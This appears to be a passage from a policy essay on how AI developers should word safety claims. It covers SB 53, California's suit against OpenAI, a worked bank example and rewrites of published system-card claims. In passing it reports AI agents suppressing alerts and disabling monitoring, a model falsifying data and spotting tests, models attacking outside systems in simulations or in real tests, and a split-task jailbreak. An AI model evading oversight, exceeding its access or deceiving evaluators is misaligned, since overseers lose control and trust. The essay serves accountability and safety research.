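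No court has ruled on these allegations. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes an OpenAI spokesperson who said the suit appears to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. The spokesperson also pointed to the technical and independent reports that OpenAI has published since July.

At least eight other states were already suing OpenAI, mostly over harm to ChatGPT's users. Florida, which sued first, in June, claims that the company aggressively marketed ChatGPT while concealing serious risks (Fortune, 2026). The Florida Attorney General also relies on a general law, the state's act against deceptive and unfair trade practices. So far, most of the legal pressure on AI safety claims has come from laws written for ordinary businesses.

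### True statements, silence and vague words

Several of these laws cover true statements that mislead. The pesticide rule explicitly bans them, and SB 53 bans "false or misleading" statements. In practice, though, true but misleading statements are much harder to act against than false ones.

OpenAI said that the July incident did not affect customer data, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face said that the intruders had accessed five customer datasets. Both statements can be true, since OpenAI presumably meant its own customers, but someone who read only OpenAI's statement could easily conclude that nobody's customers were affected. To penalise a statement like this under SB 53, the attorney general would have to show that it was about catastrophic risk, that it misled people about something important, and that the exemption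 did not apply.

Failure to disclose is even harder to penalise. Xinhua reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. The two counts may use different definitions. But even if all 27 accounts were accurate, a reader who took them for the full list would have been badly mistaken.

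SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a model, and to report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days. But a loss of control counts as critical only if it causes death or injury, or meets another narrow test, such as whether the model deceived its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. A break-in by an agent to another company's servers may meet none of these tests. The incident reports are exempt from public records requests, and the public will get only an anonymised annual summary.

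Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) adds that the state has no systematic way to check compliance and has to rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, defends SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later policy, but says that California must strengthen outside evaluation and make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents.

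The law may not restrict vague words at all. No particular event disproves "we develop AI responsibly" in the way that one missed knife disproves "detects all weapons". American courts often treat vague claims as puffery, meaning boasts that no reasonable customer would rely on. If legislators banned "safe" in AI advertising, companies would probably switch to "responsible" or "trustworthy". The EPA's treatment of "trusted" suggests one remedy, but EPA reviewers see each label in advance, and no agency reviews AI companies' blog posts.

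A developer can also benefit from vague wording in its own safety framework, because it is harder to show that a company has broken a vague promise. In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. Fortune (2026) explains that OpenAI's framework required special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, and that the group saw no sign of them. OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only to models that could also work autonomously for long periods, though it conceded that its wording was "ambiguous". The attorney general's office would not tell Fortune whether it was investigating.

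### Will companies say less?

Critics of SB 53 fear that a developer facing penalties for misleading statements will avoid discussing catastrophic risk. The ban applies to exaggerated warnings as well as false reassurance, so a cautious lawyer might advise staff never to mention the subject in interviews. The public would then hear less from the people who know most about it, which would be a much greater loss than having "proven safe" deleted from a press release.

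California's legislators reduced this risk before they passed the bill. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, they added the exemption for reasonable statements made in good faith and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. A company that thought a frank interview had a 10 per cent chance of leading to the maximum fine would now expect to lose $100,000, which is trivial for a business of this size. However, a fine this small may also fail to deter companies from lying.

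The exemption leaves developers with another reason to stay silent. Boone reports that Bonta's case cites OpenAI's admission in October that agents used inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. Bonta uses the admission as evidence that OpenAI's earlier assurances were deceptive. Other developers may decide to publish less about their failures. But the state also accuses OpenAI of withholding incidents, so staying silent carries a legal risk too.

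Evidence from securities law suggests the critics' worry is reasonable. Jonathan Rogers and Andrew Van Buskirk found in 2009 that American companies tended to give investors less information after shareholders sued them over their disclosures. Conversely, Marilyn Johnson, Ron Kasznik and Karen Nelson found in 2001 that technology companies published more forecasts after Congress shielded honest forecasts from lawsuits. Shareholder suits can cost far more than $1 million, so SB 53's penalties alone should have a weaker effect. The companies in both studies also chose how much to forecast, whereas SB 53 requires large developers to publish at least a summary of their risk assessments.

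## How to word an assurance claim

A company that fears penalties for misleading statements can still talk about safety if its claims are narrow enough to be true and specific enough for others to check.

### The parts of a claim

Suppose the bank with the savings assistant has finished its tests. The bank picked 3,000 of last year's questions at random, and markers compared the assistant's answers with staff answers. They found one seriously wrong answer from the assistant and nine from staff. The table shows how to build a claim from this invented result.

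| Part of the claim | The bank's wording | Why readers need it |
|---|---|---|
| Version and safeguards | "Version 3 of the assistant, with the filters we used on 1 May" | A result applies only to the system that someone tested. |
| Harm considered | "Answers about savings accounts that could cost a customer more than £100" | Readers may extend "safe" to harms that nobody tested. |
| Testers, access and effort | "Our staff marked the answers. An outside firm with full access spent a week trying to make the assistant exceed its permissions, and failed." | Experts can jailbreak one "red-teamed" model in ten minutes and need seven hours for another. |
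| Result and its limit | "One seriously wrong answer in 3,000. The true rate could be as high as 1 in 630." | Even a clean run leaves room for failures, and in experiments a numerical range did little harm to trust. |
| What nobody tested | "Questions about tax or pensions, or in languages other than English" | Many people presume that somebody has done all the checking. |
| What would overturn it | "New permissions for the assistant, or a banking crisis that changes what customers ask" | A safety argument no longer supports its conclusion once a premise is false. |
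| Expiry | "31 December, or the next change to the assistant" | Conclusions about AI systems can become misleading within weeks. |

The limit of 1 in 630 comes from the rule of three, with 4.7 in place of 3 because there was one failure. A system that fails 4.7 times on average would fail at most once only 5 per cent of the time. If the assistant handles 20,000 savings conversations a month, the bank should expect about 7 serious errors in that time and could see about 32.

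An assurance claim needs to give the model's instructions as well as its name to identify what someone tested. Anthropic sent Claude Fable 5.1 harmful requests in seven languages. Without any product instructions, the model avoided helping in 94.67 per cent of cases, a failure rate of about 1 in 19. With the instructions it gets on Anthropic's website, it avoided helping in 99.53 per cent, a failure rate of about 1 in 210.

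Testers can also state how strong their evidence is. Apollo Research, which had three days to test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra for deception and sabotage, found that the model falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of one task. But in about half of the samples at the highest reasoning setting, Astra wrote in its reasoning that it might be in a test. According to OpenAI, Apollo concluded that such low rates were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

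Only the upper limit comes from arithmetic, and it holds only if future questions resemble last year's, which the bank has to judge. The bank also chose the £100 threshold, decided that a week was long enough for the outside firm, and guessed which events would overturn the claim. It set the expiry date by guessing when enough will have changed to make a new test worthwhile. The claim doesn't establish whether one serious error in 3,000 is tolerable, and customers and regulators may disagree with the bank about that.

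### Six published claims, rewritten

OpenAI's launch post of September 2026, *GPT-6 Astra*, calls Astra "the world's most intelligent and aligned model". An aligned model does what its developers and users intend. OpenAI's table of alignment results compares Astra with other companies' models on only one test, OpenAI's own. Astra caused unwanted outcomes in 2.4 per cent of cases, compared with 9.5 to 18.3 per cent for three Claude models. Google's model has a column but no score. A reader of the launch claim may still think somebody has ranked all the world's models and found Astra the most trustworthy. OpenAI could have written: "On our own test of computer tasks chosen to provoke mistakes, Astra caused unwanted outcomes in 2.4 per cent of cases, compared with 9.5 per cent for the best Claude model we tested."

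The same post reports that, in OpenAI's hacking test with planted targets, Astra went beyond its assignment "in 0% of cases". Many readers will conclude that Astra stays within its limits. The test covered only two planted decoys, and OpenAI did not give the number of runs alongside the percentage, so readers cannot calculate how high the true rate might be. In different simulations run by the UK AI Security Institute, Astra took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 samples when its instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled out such access. Astra often suspected that these were simulations, so its behaviour on real systems may differ. A fairer version would be: "Astra never attacked the two decoys we planted. In a British government simulation, it attacked outside targets in about one run in eight when its instructions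 did not mention the internet."

OpenAI did give the number of tests for another zero. It took 54,218 coding tasks that its staff had given to AI models, had Astra redo the last turn of each with simulated tools, and used an automated monitor to flag bad behaviour. "Neither run produced a severity-4 flag", OpenAI wrote of Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. Severity 4 means that an action seems to be part of a broader plan against the user's wishes, so a reader may hear that Astra does not scheme. A rewrite could turn the zero into a rate that people can picture:

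"In 54,218 simulated coding tasks, our monitor found no sign that Astra was pursuing a plan against its users' wishes. On similar tasks, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 18,000. At that rate, an office that gives Astra 1,000 such tasks a day would have one case every 18 days. The monitor also flagged 34 less severe actions that users would strongly object to, or about one in 1,600 tasks."

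Even this version assumes that the monitor misses nothing and that a plan would show up in a single turn. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6 per cent of the tasks. Leaving those tasks out raises the limit only to about 1 in 16,000, but a model could also recognise a test without saying so in its reasoning.

Anthropic wrote in September 2026 that it had "not found evidence of a critical severity jailbreak" for Fable 5.1. A reader may take this to mean that nobody got past the safeguards. One outside company, Trajectory Labs, spent roughly 74 hours on the model and sent over 6,500 requests. In four sessions its testers produced a working attack on a known software flaw by splitting the job into requests that looked harmless and using a less capable model for the critical steps. Anthropic expects that weaker models could have done about as well on their own. That is a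 reasonable defence, but the short sentence omits it. Anthropic could have written: "Testers who spent roughly 74 hours on Fable 5.1 found no method that worked across tasks. In four sessions they built an attack on a known flaw by combining harmless-looking answers with help from a weaker model."

Bengio and colleagues reported that companies' tests in 2025 "could not rule out" that new models would help novices develop biological weapons. Readers may take this as an accusation or as legal caution, and they cannot tell whether the tests found something alarming or were too weak to find anything. Anthropic's results for Mythos 5.1, which is Fable 5.1 with fewer safeguards, are an example of the mixed evidence that can lead to such wording. The model scored 0.58 on a virology test on which experts averaged 0.22, but on a DNA design test it met all the criteria for only one of ten viruses.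 Anthropic could not say with full confidence whether the model had crossed its threshold. A plain version would be: "The model beat experts on a virology test but did badly on a design test. We do not know whether it could help a novice make a weapon, so we have protected it as if it could."

The last example comes from OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a short summary for Astra's launch, which describes the model as "significantly safer in higher-risk scenarios". A worried parent could think this means the model is now reliable when a teenager is in danger. The evidence is a comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol on difficult conversations. OpenAI built many of these tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, which gives any new model an advantage, and it warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary use. An accurate claim would be "On conversations chosen because our earlier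 models handled them badly, Astra gave fewer unsafe answers than GPT-5.6 Sol". Both failure rates should follow, with a sentence explaining that the test does not measure how often Astra fails in everyday use.

### Words to avoid or define

In *Risk Words You Can't Use* (The Synergist, 2005), the risk communication consultant Peter Sandman advised industrial health specialists to drop words that mean one thing to experts and another to everyone else. In his view nothing is free of risk, so nobody should call anything "safe". Specialists can say that something is safer than something else, or safer than it used to be. The aim is to replace the question "Is it safe?" with "How safe is it?"

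If people insist on the first question, Sandman recommends answering "no" and pausing until they ask what that means. This might work in a village hall, but if a bank's spokesperson tried it on television, the broadcaster would probably air the "no" without the explanation. The spokesperson could make the same point by answering the better question straight away.

He also rejects "acceptably safe", the phrase Feakins and colleagues use for safety cases, because the speaker has no right to decide what is acceptable to the listener. The phrase can still be useful among engineers who have agreed on a limit, but in a public claim the company should state the limit and who set it.

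The entries below for "safe", "acceptably safe", "conservative", "significant" and "confident" draw on Sandman's column. The others apply his principle to words common in AI.

| Word | What a reader may hear | What to write instead |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Nobody can come to harm. | How often the harm occurred, or "safer than" a named alternative, with both rates |
| Acceptably safe | The company has decided what risk I should put up with. | The limit, and who set it |
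| Proven | It is certain in every case. | The number of tests and the upper limit, or the theorem and its assumptions |
| Certified | An official body vouches for the whole product. | Who certified which version, against what standard and when |
| No evidence of | Experts looked hard and it isn't there. | Who looked, for how long, and how common the problem could be without their finding it |
| Rigorously tested | It passed. | The kind and number of tests, and the failures |
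| Conservative | The true figure is probably worse. | "We assumed the worst" |
| Significant | Large, or important to me | The size of the change |
| Confident | The company expects no bad news. | The range, and what would change the company's mind |

The word "conservative" can reverse a message. Anthropic wrote that it had "conservatively treated" earlier models as able to help people make known chemical or biological weapons, meaning that it took precautions without being sure they were necessary. Sandman points out that most people think a conservative estimate is a low one. They could therefore conclude that the models are more dangerous than Anthropic admits.

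### One claim at three lengths

Most people who come across the bank's claim will see only its headline:

"Our savings assistant made fewer serious errors than our staff in a test of 3,000 questions."

A customer who opens the page could then read a paragraph:

"We gave version 3 of our assistant 3,000 questions that customers asked us last year about savings accounts. It gave one answer that could have cost a customer more than £100, while our staff gave nine. On similar questions, the assistant's rate of such answers could be as high as 1 in 630, so we ask that you check with us before you move a large sum. We did not test questions about tax or pensions, or questions not in English. This result expires on 31 December, or sooner if we change the assistant."

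The technical note is for auditors, journalists and competitors:

"We tested version 3 of the assistant, with its instructions and filters frozen on 1 May, on 3,000 questions drawn at random from all English questions about savings in the previous year. Staff answered the same questions, and markers assessed the answers without knowing who had written them. The assistant made 1 serious error and staff made 9 (one-sided exact test, p = 0.01). The upper 95 per cent limit on the assistant's rate of serious errors is 0.16 per cent. Markers found 58 of 60 planted errors, and the limit makes no allowance for errors they missed. Our main assumption is that future questions will resemble last year's. We will withdraw the result if the assistant's permissions change, if a banking crisis changes what customers ask, or if monthly checks show an error rate above 1 in 630."

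These versions are consistent because each longer one adds detail without taking anything back. One check is whether someone who had read only the headline would feel misled after reading the note. "Safer than a human adviser" would fail this check, because the bank tested savings questions and not financial advice. The headline above leaves out the upper limit, but it includes "in a test of 3,000 questions", so readers know that the evidence is a test and how large it was.

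Many people read only the title, so a vague one wastes a chance to inform them. Dragan and Popa (2026) introduced Google's approach to safety for a new model under the title *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, which states no finding. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has separate sections on outside testing and evaluation awareness, so the company had material for a title that stated one.

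### Four objections

Hedges can protect the speaker more than the reader. No number of mistakes would disprove the warning "AI can make mistakes", but 100 serious errors in 20,000 conversations would disprove the bank's upper limit. A useful test of any qualification is whether it tells the reader something that could turn out to be wrong. Listing what nobody tested can also become an excuse. If the bank knows it has not tested tax questions, it should have the assistant pass them to staff instead of answering them with a disclaimer.

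A second difficulty is that readers skip detail. The Fable 5.1 system card has more than 200 pages, with the sentence about critical jailbreaks on page 3 and Trajectory Labs' 74 hours on page 57. Few people who read the first will reach the second, just as few of Budescu's participants opened the table defining the probability words. The most important limit therefore has to be in the same sentence as the claim, or the next one. OpenAI's safety overview does part of this well. It is about a page long, and one of its seven points is the unwelcome news that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor.

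Journalists shorten too, and a company can't control what they cut. Android Central's headline, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*, is much more reassuring than the line beneath it, which warns that the model can hide its reasoning from internal monitors. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) quoted OpenAI's full caveat about evading monitors and explained that it was based mostly on tests in which researchers told the model to evade them. The caveat was a complete sentence that made sense alone, which probably made it easier to quote. Two articles are little evidence, but a company loses nothing by writing its caveats this way.

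The hardest objection is that the bank, by publishing its error rate, could lose customers to a rival that simply calls its assistant safe. Fox Business' *OpenAI unveils GPT-6 Astra with major advances in AI capabilities* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the network that Astra sets "a new standard" for safety. That phrase is easier to remember than a careful table of results. Petersen's vaccine experiments also suggest that a company that discloses drawbacks will lose some customers.

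A rival that simply claims to be "safe" may have less of an advantage than it seems, since neither a certificate nor a claim of mathematical proof reliably increased investment in Tausch's robo-adviser experiment. A precise claim can also attract customers. For anyone who wonders what "safe" means, "one serious error in 3,000, against nine for our staff" is a better advertisement. Careful wording still won't keep some honest companies from losing business. A common format for reporting error rates would help more, because customers who see rates from four banks will notice that a fifth has published none.

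### Testing the wording on readers

A company can test its wording much as it tests its model. It should start by writing down what readers should and should not conclude. The bank wants customers to know that the assistant sometimes makes serious errors and that the test did not cover tax. It does not want them to think that a regulator approved the assistant or that the assistant is wrong half the time.

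Next, someone who did not write the claim shows it to about a dozen customers, one at a time, and asks each to explain in their own words what the bank is promising. The interviewer should not correct or help them. A dozen interviews cannot show how common a misreading is, but they are an easy way to find misreadings that the claim's writers did not expect.

The bank can then run a randomised experiment in which some people read the old wording, some the new wording and some nothing at all. The questions need right answers, such as these:

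- Out of 30,000 savings questions, about how many serious errors would you expect?
- Did the bank test questions about tax?
- Who did the testing?
- If the bank changes the assistant next week, does this result still apply?

Asking people whether they understood is a poor substitute for testing their understanding. Tausch's "mathematically verified" label made people feel better informed, but nobody checked whether they were. The bank should measure trust and willingness to use the assistant separately, because wording can raise one and lower the other.

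If about 400 people read each version, the bank has roughly an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in correct answers from 50 to 60 per cent. With 100 people per version, it would probably miss a rise that small. The experiment should include people who read only the headline and people who use English as a second language. If possible, the bank should test readers again a week later, when they will have forgotten most of the details.

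The bank also has to decide beforehand what counts as success. A version that makes people more willing to use the assistant but no better at answering the questions advertises the assistant without explaining the claim. The marketing department will be tempted to choose that version, so someone else should decide. The bank could publish the questions and scores with the claim so that outsiders can check whether it chose the clearest wording.

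### Correcting a claim after an incident

The bank first has to work out whether the wrong answer about deposit protection, which cost a customer £4,000, contradicts its claim. The claim allowed for several serious errors a month, so this error alone does not contradict it. But suppose the bank finds that the assistant gets most questions about deposit protection wrong, and that such questions were rare last year and are common now. Then the assumption that future questions resemble past ones has failed, and the bank should withdraw the claim even if the overall error rate is still below 1 in 630.

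A correction should repeat the old claim, identify the part that failed and explain what has changed:

"In May we told you that our assistant made one serious error in 3,000 savings questions. We have withdrawn that result. Customers now ask far more questions about deposit protection than last year, and the assistant often gets them wrong. Our staff have answered these questions instead since Monday. We are contacting everyone who received a wrong answer, and we will publish a new test result by 1 March."

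If the bank doesn't yet know the cause, it should say so and give a date for the next update. Anthropic had to withdraw its first explanation of why its models had broken into other organisations' systems, and a company that guesses wrongly has to correct its explanation as well as the original fault. The customer who lost £4,000 also needs compensation and an apology. Sandman warns that stock expressions of feeling have lost their meaning because people overuse them insincerely, and suggests plainer ones such as "I feel terrible that…".

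AI developers already correct their technical documents fairly openly. Anthropic added a dated list of corrections to the front of the Fable 5 system card two days after release. OpenAI keeps a similar log for Astra. On 9 September, six days after the launch, it added a warning that the absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. On 22 September, it revised Astra's scores on a set of health tests because it had set up the tests wrongly.

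Corrections and caveats in a long document may not reach people who read only the short one. OpenAI's summary of the alignment results in the Astra system card ends with a sentence directing readers to the limits that evaluation awareness creates. The shorter safety overview repeats the summary without that sentence. The launch post gives 63.4 per cent for Astra on one of the health tests, while the corrected card gives 64.7. That difference is trivial, but a serious correction has to appear everywhere the original claim did, and at least as prominently.

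Companies also revise judgements that have no number attached. OpenAI did this clearly just before Astra's launch. It restated its earlier view that the model "might reach" its critical level of hacking ability, then said that after further tests it believed the model had reached that level. In July 2026, Anthropic wrote that it had assessed Fable 5's alignment risk as very low. By September it called the risk of catastrophic harm from its models "low rather than very low", citing uncertainty after the recent security incidents, although it thought its arguments probably still supported a lower rating.

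Anthropic named both ratings and gave its reason, which is most of what a correction needs. But few readers will know how much worse "low" is than "very low", and some may find "low" reassuring. Anthropic could have added: "Our models got into other organisations' real systems during tests, and our checks had not shown that they might, so we are less sure of our earlier reasoning. We have no reliable figure for this risk before or after the change."
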